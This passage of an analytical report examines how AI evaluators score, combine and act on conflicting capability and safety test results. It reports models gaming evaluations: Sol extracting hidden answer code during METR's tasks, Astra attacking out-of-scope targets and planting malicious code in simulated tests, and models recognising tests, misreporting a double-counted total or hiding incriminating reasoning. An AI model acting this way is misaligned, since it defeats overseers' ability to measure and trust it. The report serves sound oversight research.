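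The important setting in AISI's cyber tests is the limit on how much text the model may process, normally 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, but acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

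Testing every model with the same set-up is therefore right for ranking them, but a decision about dangerous capabilities needs the strongest set-up a realistic attacker could assemble. The right set-up is less obvious for tests of behaviour, because more reasoning can make a model act better or worse. Sol's 55.4% attack rate on the honeypot came from runs at maximum reasoning effort, while OpenAI reported 48% in its launch announcement. A difference in reasoning effort may explain the gap.

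### The same scoring

Even a single set of runs can produce conflicting results if evaluators score it in different ways. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

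| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if evaluators discard the five attempts. The scoring rule alone therefore determines whether the model is above or below 50% on these tasks.

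Each rule can mislead. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's limits, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

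METR did not consider any of the figures robust. All three depend on how well it detected cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as a success under every rule. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats. 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks. Sol's rank also depends on which rule is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

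METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing the scoring rule before the test and also publishing the results under alternative rules. If the model falls on the same side of the threshold under every rule, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, they need to fix the loopholes in the affected tasks and rerun them.

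### A difference larger than chance

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one did so in 6 of 10. Two equally capable checkpoints could produce these results, because models do not act identically on every attempt.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this unlikely if the checkpoints are equally capable. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the checkpoints do not differ, any set of 9 attempts was equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 167,960 such sets. The number of sets that give the first checkpoint exactly *k* successes is:

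C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 10. For 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes, the formula gives 10, 450, 5,400 and 25,200 sets, or 31,060 in total. Gaps of the same size in the other direction, where the first checkpoint does better, account for another 31,060. The two-sided p-value is therefore:

62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

So equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap this large in about 37% of such comparisons. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they treat a difference as real. Given the first checkpoint's 3 successes, the newer one would have needed 9 out of 10 to meet that threshold (p ≈ 0.02), because 8 would have given p ≈ 0.07.

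More runs would help. The same success rates of 30% and 60% would give a p-value of 0.11 with 20 runs of each checkpoint, and 0.04 with 30. However, new runs might show a smaller gap by chance. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 49 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. For true rates of 30% and 40%, it would need about 375. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, so evaluators may not be able to afford that many.

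They can also get more information from each run. AISI records how many of the 32 steps a model completes, and the first checkpoint averaged 22. Comparing average steps distinguishes an attempt that failed near the end from one that failed immediately, which counting only full successes does not.

Ten runs are too few to tell whether the checkpoints differ, so a high p-value does not show that they are equal. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10 it is 26% to 88%. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which gave AISI another reason to think it was stronger. A difference of one success in ten needs no explanation. For example, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, and AISI later reported 3 in 10.

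Whether the results disagree also depends on the threshold. Succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts and in 6 out of 10 both show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, so the results agree if that is the threshold. If the threshold were success in at least half of all attempts, neither result would be enough to establish whether the model meets it.

### A valid test

A test may pass all these checks and still measure the wrong thing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model investigates a failing computer job and should conclude that it must not take a machine out of service. Claude Opus 4.7 scored better than Mythos 5 only because it was more hesitant to act in general, not because it investigated more thoroughly. Adding cases in which the model should take the machine out of service would help distinguish thorough models from hesitant ones.

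Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, and it can greatly weaken a good result. As an invented example, suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in 80% of the scenarios it believes are real, but never in those it recognises as tests. A well-aligned model never misbehaves, and the two models are equally likely before testing. If the bad model recognises no tests, it passes a given scenario 20% of the time, so a pass is five times as likely to come from the good model. If it recognises 90% of tests, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass is barely evidence of good alignment. If it recognises every test, more runs of the same kind can't help distinguish it from the good model.

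Developers mostly measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, the rates were 9.6% for Astra, 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models that originally did the work. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models.

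But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In AISI's tests of whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, the model mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. Yet when AISI showed it pairs of real and imitation records and asked which was real, it chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that Opus 5 makes the distinction unprompted, but it does mean that a low rate of remarks isn't enough to conclude that the tests fooled the model.

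Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In an expense-checking task, an earlier version of Opus 5 noticed that it might count a receipt twice and wrote that it would mention the overlap. The tool translated the model's internal activity at that point as "maybe the grader is lenient". The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without a warning, and its written reasoning never mentioned a grader. The translation may be unreliable, but the example suggests that searching a model's written reasoning can miss a lot.

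Measures of evaluation awareness can also conflict. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found the model made more remarks about testing than its recent predecessors did, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

Developers and outside evaluators have tried several remedies:

- More realistic tests. AISI and Anthropic worked on new methods to make scenarios harder to distinguish from real use, and AISI credits them for the low rate of remarks from Opus 5. OpenAI had a model judge which of two records was the original and which was Astra's replay. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that would mean it could not tell them apart.
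- Separate results for tests that the model did not appear to recognise. Astra's lead over Sol in serious flags did not shrink when OpenAI left out the replayed tasks in which either model showed awareness: Astra had about 57% fewer. Awareness that the models put into words therefore does not explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness still could.
- Treatment as contaminated evidence. OpenAI writes that results from tests in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated much like results from tests it saw during training. It also looks for cases in which that reasoning seems to have led to the good behaviour, which would undermine the result more than a passing remark.

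All of these remedies except the first depend on what the model writes, which may be becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Disagreements that survive

Some conflicts remain after all these checks, for example when several tests stand in for an ability that nobody can measure directly. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to replace scarce, world-leading experts in developing a novel weapon. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to this threshold, and slightly better on some. Other evidence favoured Mythos 5, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable overall and below the threshold. Better records or more runs might not have removed the disagreement, because someone still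 had to judge which evidence was closest to the real task.

The clearest conflict about Astra's behaviour is whether it attacks systems outside its assignment. It never did so in OpenAI's honeypot test. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes by inventing identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. No real systems were involved.

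Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two tests. Astra legitimately solved 1.3% of the honeypot tasks, which implies at least 75 runs. If it attacked out-of-scope targets 12% of the time in both tests and the runs were independent, the probability of 75 runs without such an attack would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The instructions may account for part of the difference, since attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. But they do not explain why Astra left OpenAI's honeypot alone, because that test also relied on the model to infer that the honeypot was off limits. The settings also differed, with OpenAI planting two services close to the assigned target and AISI offering a whole simulated internet. Astra may have learned to respect the kind of boundary in OpenAI's test but not the kind in AISI's.

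Evaluation awareness makes both results harder to interpret. In the honeypot test, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which might have made it more careful. In AISI's test, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But AISI noted that in past incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI released Astra.

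## Acting on a missing, unfinished or inconclusive evaluation

An important question is often still open when the release date arrives, as with AISI's unfinished experiments on Astra. A developer can gather the missing evidence, allow for its absence with a safety margin, or treat the model as past the threshold until better evidence is available. The choice depends partly on why the evidence is missing.

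### Repairing the gap

Sometimes nobody has run the relevant test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists seven kinds of biology evaluation for a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. None is a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, even though OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. OpenAI instead asked seven experts to judge how much the model would help people with different levels of skill. The developer should run the missing test. If that would take too long, it should record the question as unanswered, because good results on other tests do not answer it.

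A developer may also run only part of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, reports that technical problems limited the company to 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. The model succeeded about 90% of the time on those tasks. Its score on all 40 would have been about 77% if it had failed the other six, and about 92% if it had solved them. If both figures fall on the same side of the threshold, the missing tasks don't matter. Otherwise, the developer should finish the test or assume the higher figure.

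This calculation doesn't help if the test went wrong partway through. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below those of o3, an older model. SecureBio would have had to repeat the test with the full product to find out what it could do.

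If a developer has results only from an earlier checkpoint and no time to repeat even a sample of the tasks on the release version, it should still count a dangerous result. A reassuring result is weak evidence if training has continued. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints, found that some did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomous work, and counted the highest score any of them achieved. This makes false alarms more likely, because it may be that no single version has all those strengths, but it prevents the developer from relying on whichever checkpoint looks safest.

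When models score at or near the maximum on a test, the developer needs a harder one. ChatGPT agent had a perfect score in six of the eight categories of OpenAI's standard test for prohibited content. On a newer set of long, difficult conversations, its scores ranged from 80% to 99%, which left room to see differences. OpenAI also replaced its hacking challenges, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new ones. Comparing ChatGPT agent's new score with older models' scores on the old challenges would have made it look much weaker than it was, so OpenAI reran two older models on the new set. A developer that has no harder test must use other kinds of evidence or assume that the model has reached the threshold.

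### How much a run of failures can rule out

Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous task *n* times and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. With any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives:

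*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* is about 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Attempts without a success | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A model that fails a task ten times in a row might still succeed at it about one time in four. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex failed 3 of the 15 simulated network attacks, meaning it never succeeded in 16 attempts at each. Its true success rate on each of those three could have been as high as 17%.

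That matters because attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 17% chance of success, an attacker who made 16 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 10%, evaluators would need about 455 failures in a row, or 28 times as many attempts as the attacker makes.

The same formula applies to tests of behaviour. If Astra left OpenAI's honeypot alone in exactly 75 runs, the fewest the published figures allow, the upper limit on its attack rate in that test would be about 4%.

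The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally difficult. Fifty attempts at one task set a limit for that task only, and are weak evidence about a different one. Developers' own intervals may also be too narrow. OpenAI calculates many of its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the attempts it recorded. It warns that the results can be misleadingly precise when there are few attempts and the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If every recorded attempt failed, every random sample also contains only failures, and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%.

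### Safety margins

The limit of 3/*n* accounts for chance but not for weak elicitation. A model that failed 50 times with poor tools might succeed with better ones. To allow for this, a safety margin requires the developer to act at a score below the one that would indicate real danger.

A developer can choose the margin by looking at how much improved elicitation has raised scores in the past. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. As a hypothetical example, if a score of 60 on some test would indicate a dangerous capability, and better scaffolding is expected to double scores at most, the developer should act at 30, because a model with that score could reach 60 with better scaffolding.

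The allowance for chance is in addition to this. With no successes in 50 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 5.8%, and doubling it for weak elicitation gives about 12%.

Past improvements vary too much for this method to give a reliable number. On the buffer-overflow benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart cite, better scaffolding raised the score on a single attempt from 5% to 71%, a factor of 14. In the invented example, a margin that wide would require action at a score of 4, which almost every model would reach.

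The margin for what attackers might add can be narrower when the test elicits the model's capabilities better. When testing GPT-5.3-Codex, Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge, condensed the history when it grew too long, and made the model continue when it gave up. Even a result from this kind of set-up needs some margin, because people will go on improving the tools around a model after its release.

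### Precautionary determinations

When a model's results fall inside the safety margin, the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but may also be unable to show that it has. The developer can then apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need. When it announced the decision, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required this protection. It did rule out the need for the next level up.

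The new safeguards included classifiers that checked prompts and answers in real time for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

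The evidence about ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, was mixed. A version without refusals did better than earlier models on questions about correcting laboratory procedures, but worse than the median expert score of 42%. On a test of practical know-how, it beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Experts who tried the model thought that it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

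OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High because earlier models had nearly reached the threshold. Each improvement looked minor, but several together could take a model over it. This is a good reason for precaution, since a developer that only compared each model with the last might never see an improvement large enough to act on. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

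OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed advice on research that could be misused. A fast classifier also screened all of the product's traffic for biology and passed any it found to a second model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. These figures would differ for ordinary traffic, but such precautions clearly hinder legitimate biologists.

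OpenAI used a more explicit rule for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had studied past cyber incidents and concluded that severe harm required skill in finding exploitable flaws, automating whole attacks, and operating consistently. It measured each skill with a benchmark and gave each benchmark a "canary threshold". A model that missed any threshold lacked a necessary skill, but one that met them all might still fall short of High capability, because the benchmarks left out important obstacles such as active defenders.

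GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet all three thresholds. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI treated the model as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". The company monitored conversations for dangerous cyber work, recorded each account's violations, and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. It also required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

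OpenAI's rule is clear, but its outcome can depend on very small differences. The company wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough to count as High. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce. GPT-5.3-Codex improved much more clearly on the simulated networks, but a canary threshold between 87% and 90% would leave almost no safety margin below it.

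Astra is the clearest case of a precautionary determination that further testing later confirmed. OpenAI had not released the model when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, so the first safeguards applied to its own work. They included isolated test environments, less access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. Automated monitors checked Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training, and could trigger a security response. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary and said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

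By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence, including the experts' successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. On OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, which contained 20 serious flaws, Astra also found and used two more that were previously unknown. OpenAI now wrote that it believed Astra met the threshold. Besides the limits on advanced cyber work, the release version refused a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considered risky.

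### Ruling out a threshold with a staff survey

Anthropic made the opposite choice in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI research threshold, though it admitted that this assessment was subjective. The company could easily rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher if its benchmark scores fell below certain cutoffs, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its employees.

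According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question in Anthropic's survey of 16 people was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people initially chose a higher one.

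Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could claim at most that the other 15 people put the chance below 50%. The system card, however, had stated that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

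The survey is weak evidence for ruling anything out. All 15 people could have thought that the chance was 40%, and the result would have looked the same. METR recommended an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also objected to the following features of the survey:

- Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If someone had misunderstood the question and given too low an answer, nobody would have found out. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.
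- The survey told people that it was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". This may have encouraged low answers.
- People are often bad at judging how much AI affects their work, as METR had found in its own trials with software developers. They may be even worse at guessing what a model could do with tools that they haven't tried.

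METR also wanted a larger sample. That would measure employees' views more accurately, but it would not correct a mistake that most of them share. Employees disagreed widely even on a question closer to their daily experience. According to the system card passage quoted in *The Memo* (2026), their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some respondents also thought that the model might already meet the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding.

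METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a scientific field. Anthropic could not have had that evidence from use before release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought the release was correct but the process behind it was breaking down.

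Anthropic's decision was less risky than the survey alone suggests. Its separate sabotage report was meant to meet the standard for models past the threshold, so the company accepted one of the obligations of a precautionary determination without making that determination. Still, its policy at the time required a compelling case, and a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%" contributed little to it.

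### A large trial that left the question open

A much more careful study can also be inconclusive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work out the procedures for themselves. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

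The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is only weak evidence that AI did not help, because too few people succeeded for the trial to detect a difference reliably. The team had planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% of people would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would have required about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

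Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The team also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. The team then pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial, which also included using a pipette and measuring genetic material, and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had not planned this pooled analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

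The interval includes a reduction in success of about a quarter and an increase of more than two and a half times. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much help a developer considers dangerous. The trial would be fairly good evidence that these models were below the threshold for users like these if only a fivefold increase mattered, but it would be inconclusive if an increase of one and a half times did. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful" help for a novice and gives no number, and experts have not agreed on one.

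The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make its results too high or too low. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be serious obstacles for an attacker. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst case, partly because models and tools had improved since the trial. They published in February 2026, seven months after OpenAI made its precautionary determination about ChatGPT agent, and waiting for their results would have left OpenAI with much the same uncertainty.

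### Whether repeated precaution blurs the warning

If even large trials leave this much doubt, developers may have to make precautionary determinations for one model after another. Anthropic itself raised the objection in February 2026 that repeated precaution can make warnings less clear. If a developer gives the same rating to a model it knows is dangerous and a model it is merely unsure about, outsiders cannot easily tell how worried to be.

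Public discussion shows signs of this confusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while the company said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence (Fortune, 2026). After Anthropic released Opus 4, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

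A warning becomes less informative as the developer becomes less selective about which models it flags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 of 10 models are past a threshold. If the developer flags those two and two doubtful ones, a flagged model has a 50% chance of being past the threshold. If it flags all ten, the chance is 20%, the same as for a model picked at random, so the flag gives outsiders no information.

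OpenAI was selective about its cyber ratings. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex to be very capable but below High before it took the precautionary approach with GPT-5.3-Codex. With Astra, it also made clear when its suspicion had become a finding. The objection is stronger in biology. OpenAI used nearly the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". By then, outsiders could learn little new about any particular model from its rating.

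But the safeguards work whether or not the public pays attention to the rating. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. If developers waited for definitive evidence to keep the rating meaningful, they would communicate more clearly but would more often miss a dangerous model.

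Developers can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the finding and the safeguards as separate statements, for example "threshold not ruled out" and "High safeguards applied". They can also specify which result would settle the question and when they expect it. Anthropic partly did this with Opus 4, when it wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

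## Averaging, gating or deferring to combine the results

After a developer has checked that its results conflict and filled the gaps it can, it still has to combine them into one decision. Averaging merges the results into one figure, so a good result can offset a bad one. Gating requires the model to pass every test, so a single failure blocks release. Deferring means following one chosen evaluator, test or body. The same results can lead to release under one rule and delay under another, and a framework that calls for "holistic judgment" leaves open which rule to use.

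### Averaging repeated measurements

Averaging suits several noisy measurements of the same quantity. Suppose that a test's score is typically off by 10 points each time evaluators run it, purely by chance. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the mean of *n* runs is:

10 / √*n*

If a single evaluation run has a typical error of 10 percentage points, averaging four independent runs reduces the error to 5 points and averaging sixteen reduces it to 2.5, because high and low errors partly cancel. Larger rounds of testing should count for more. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts in one round and 20 of 40 in another, the success rate over all 50 attempts, 44%, is a better estimate than the mean of the two percentages, 35%.

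Averaging repeated runs only removes errors that vary from run to run. If poor scaffolding lowers every score by 15 points, the mean of a thousand runs is still 15 points too low. A developer also shouldn't average results from weak and strong elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the buffer overflow tests with weak elicitation and 71% with strong elicitation. The developer should use the 71%, because the mean of 38% describes neither set-up.

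### Averaging across hazards

Averaging fails when the results concern different dangers, because a model that is little help with cyberattacks can still help someone make a pathogen. Suppose a developer scores a model from 0 to 100 on five hazards and considers anything above 50 too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The model scores 20, 25, 30 and 35 on four of them and 90 in biology. The average is 40, so the model passes, although it is far over the limit in biology.

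The average also depends on how many low-scoring hazards the developer tests. If the developer adds five more hazards and the model scores 20 on each, the average falls to 30 and the model looks safer, though nothing about it has changed. Giving biology more weight helps only if the weight is large. In the original example, biology would need more than 36% of the total weight to raise the average above 50.

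Real indices can hide differences in the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it judged that Astra, but not Sol, had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the gap between the two models was very small on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Such an index is useful for tracking general progress, but it cannot replace a separate finding for each threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biology, cyber and self-improvement under separate headings.

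### Merging experts' probabilities

Different ways of averaging experts' estimates of the same probability can give very different answers.

Suppose that three experts estimate the chance that a model is past a threshold. Two say 1% and one says 40%. The plain mean is:

(1% + 1% + 40%) / 3 = 14%

The usual alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so 1% becomes 1/99, or 0.0101, and 40% becomes 40/60, or 0.667. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

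∛(0.0101 × 0.0101 × 0.667) ≈ 0.041

Converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.041 / 1.041, or 3.9%.

If the developer adds safeguards whenever the probability is above 5% (a limit that would depend on how the drawbacks of safeguards compare with the harm they prevent), the same estimates require safeguards under the plain mean but not under the geometric mean. The worried expert can trigger safeguards with any estimate above 13% under the plain mean, but needs about 59% under the geometric mean.

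The plain mean is appropriate if one of the three experts is right and the developer has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall probability of danger is 14%. The mean also gives the correct expected harm, because making a harm 40 times as likely makes the expected harm 40 times as large, but a single alarmist can dominate the result.

The geometric mean makes more sense if the three experts are reading the same evidence with some error, since it gives a confident "almost certainly not" as much influence as a confident "almost certainly". But this makes it very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If one of the two calm experts said 0.01% instead of 1%, the plain mean would only fall from 14% to 13.7%, while the geometric mean would fall from 3.9% to 0.9%. Few people can reliably tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance for something that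 has never happened. If any expert said 0%, the geometric mean would be 0% whatever the others thought.

For severe harms, the plain mean of the experts' estimates is usually the safer choice. Before combining the estimates, the developer should ask the experts for their reasons. If the most worried expert has seen a successful attack that the others don't know about, they should all examine it and estimate again, because no formula can recover the evidence behind an estimate from the number alone.

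### Gating

In the example with five hazards, a gate at 50 on each hazard would block the model because it scores 90 in biology. Gating is right whenever a single failure could cause unacceptable harm. xAI's framework uses gating, so a model that does very well on the limit for restricted queries must still meet the limit for lying.

A developer can also put several gates in front of the same hazard. Suppose that each of three tests catches 70% of dangerous models, and that their errors are independent. A dangerous model gets past one test 30% of the time, and past all three:

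0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of the time. Three mediocre tests therefore make a good one.

Requiring a model to pass every gate causes more false alarms. If each of ten independent gates wrongly flags 5% of safe models, only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of safe models pass all ten, and the other 40% fail at least one. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each gate could flag only about 0.5% of safe models, and gates that lenient would catch fewer dangerous ones.

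A developer that gets many false alarms will want to retest the models that fail. Retesting is reasonable if the developer finds a specific fault in the test, but retesting without one weakens the gate. A dangerous model that a test catches 70% of the time has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. If the developer retests, it should combine the results of all the attempts, including the original failure.

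Gating can also let through a model that is close to the limit for every hazard. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe through each of five independent hazards, and the limit for each is 5%. It passes every gate, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. A developer that uses gates therefore also needs a limit on total risk.

It also matters whether a model must be cleared by every test or by only one. Under OpenAI's canary thresholds for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model could avoid the High rating by falling short on any one of three tests. If each test detected a dangerous model 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would detect it only 73% of the time, so this rule would miss 27% of dangerous models. A rule that acted on any one detection would miss 0.1%. OpenAI's rule is defensible if a model can't do severe damage without all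 three of the tested skills, but it needs very sensitive tests or low thresholds.

### Shared blind spots

The figures of 2.7% and 40% are both based on the assumption that the tests err independently. But tests often share a weakness. They may use the same scaffolding or draw on the same published questions, or the model may recognise them all as tests.

Suppose that 20% of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well in all of them. Each test catches 87.5% of the other dangerous models, with independent errors. Each test still catches 70% of dangerous models overall (0.8 × 87.5%), so its record looks the same as before. But the share of dangerous models that get past all three is now:

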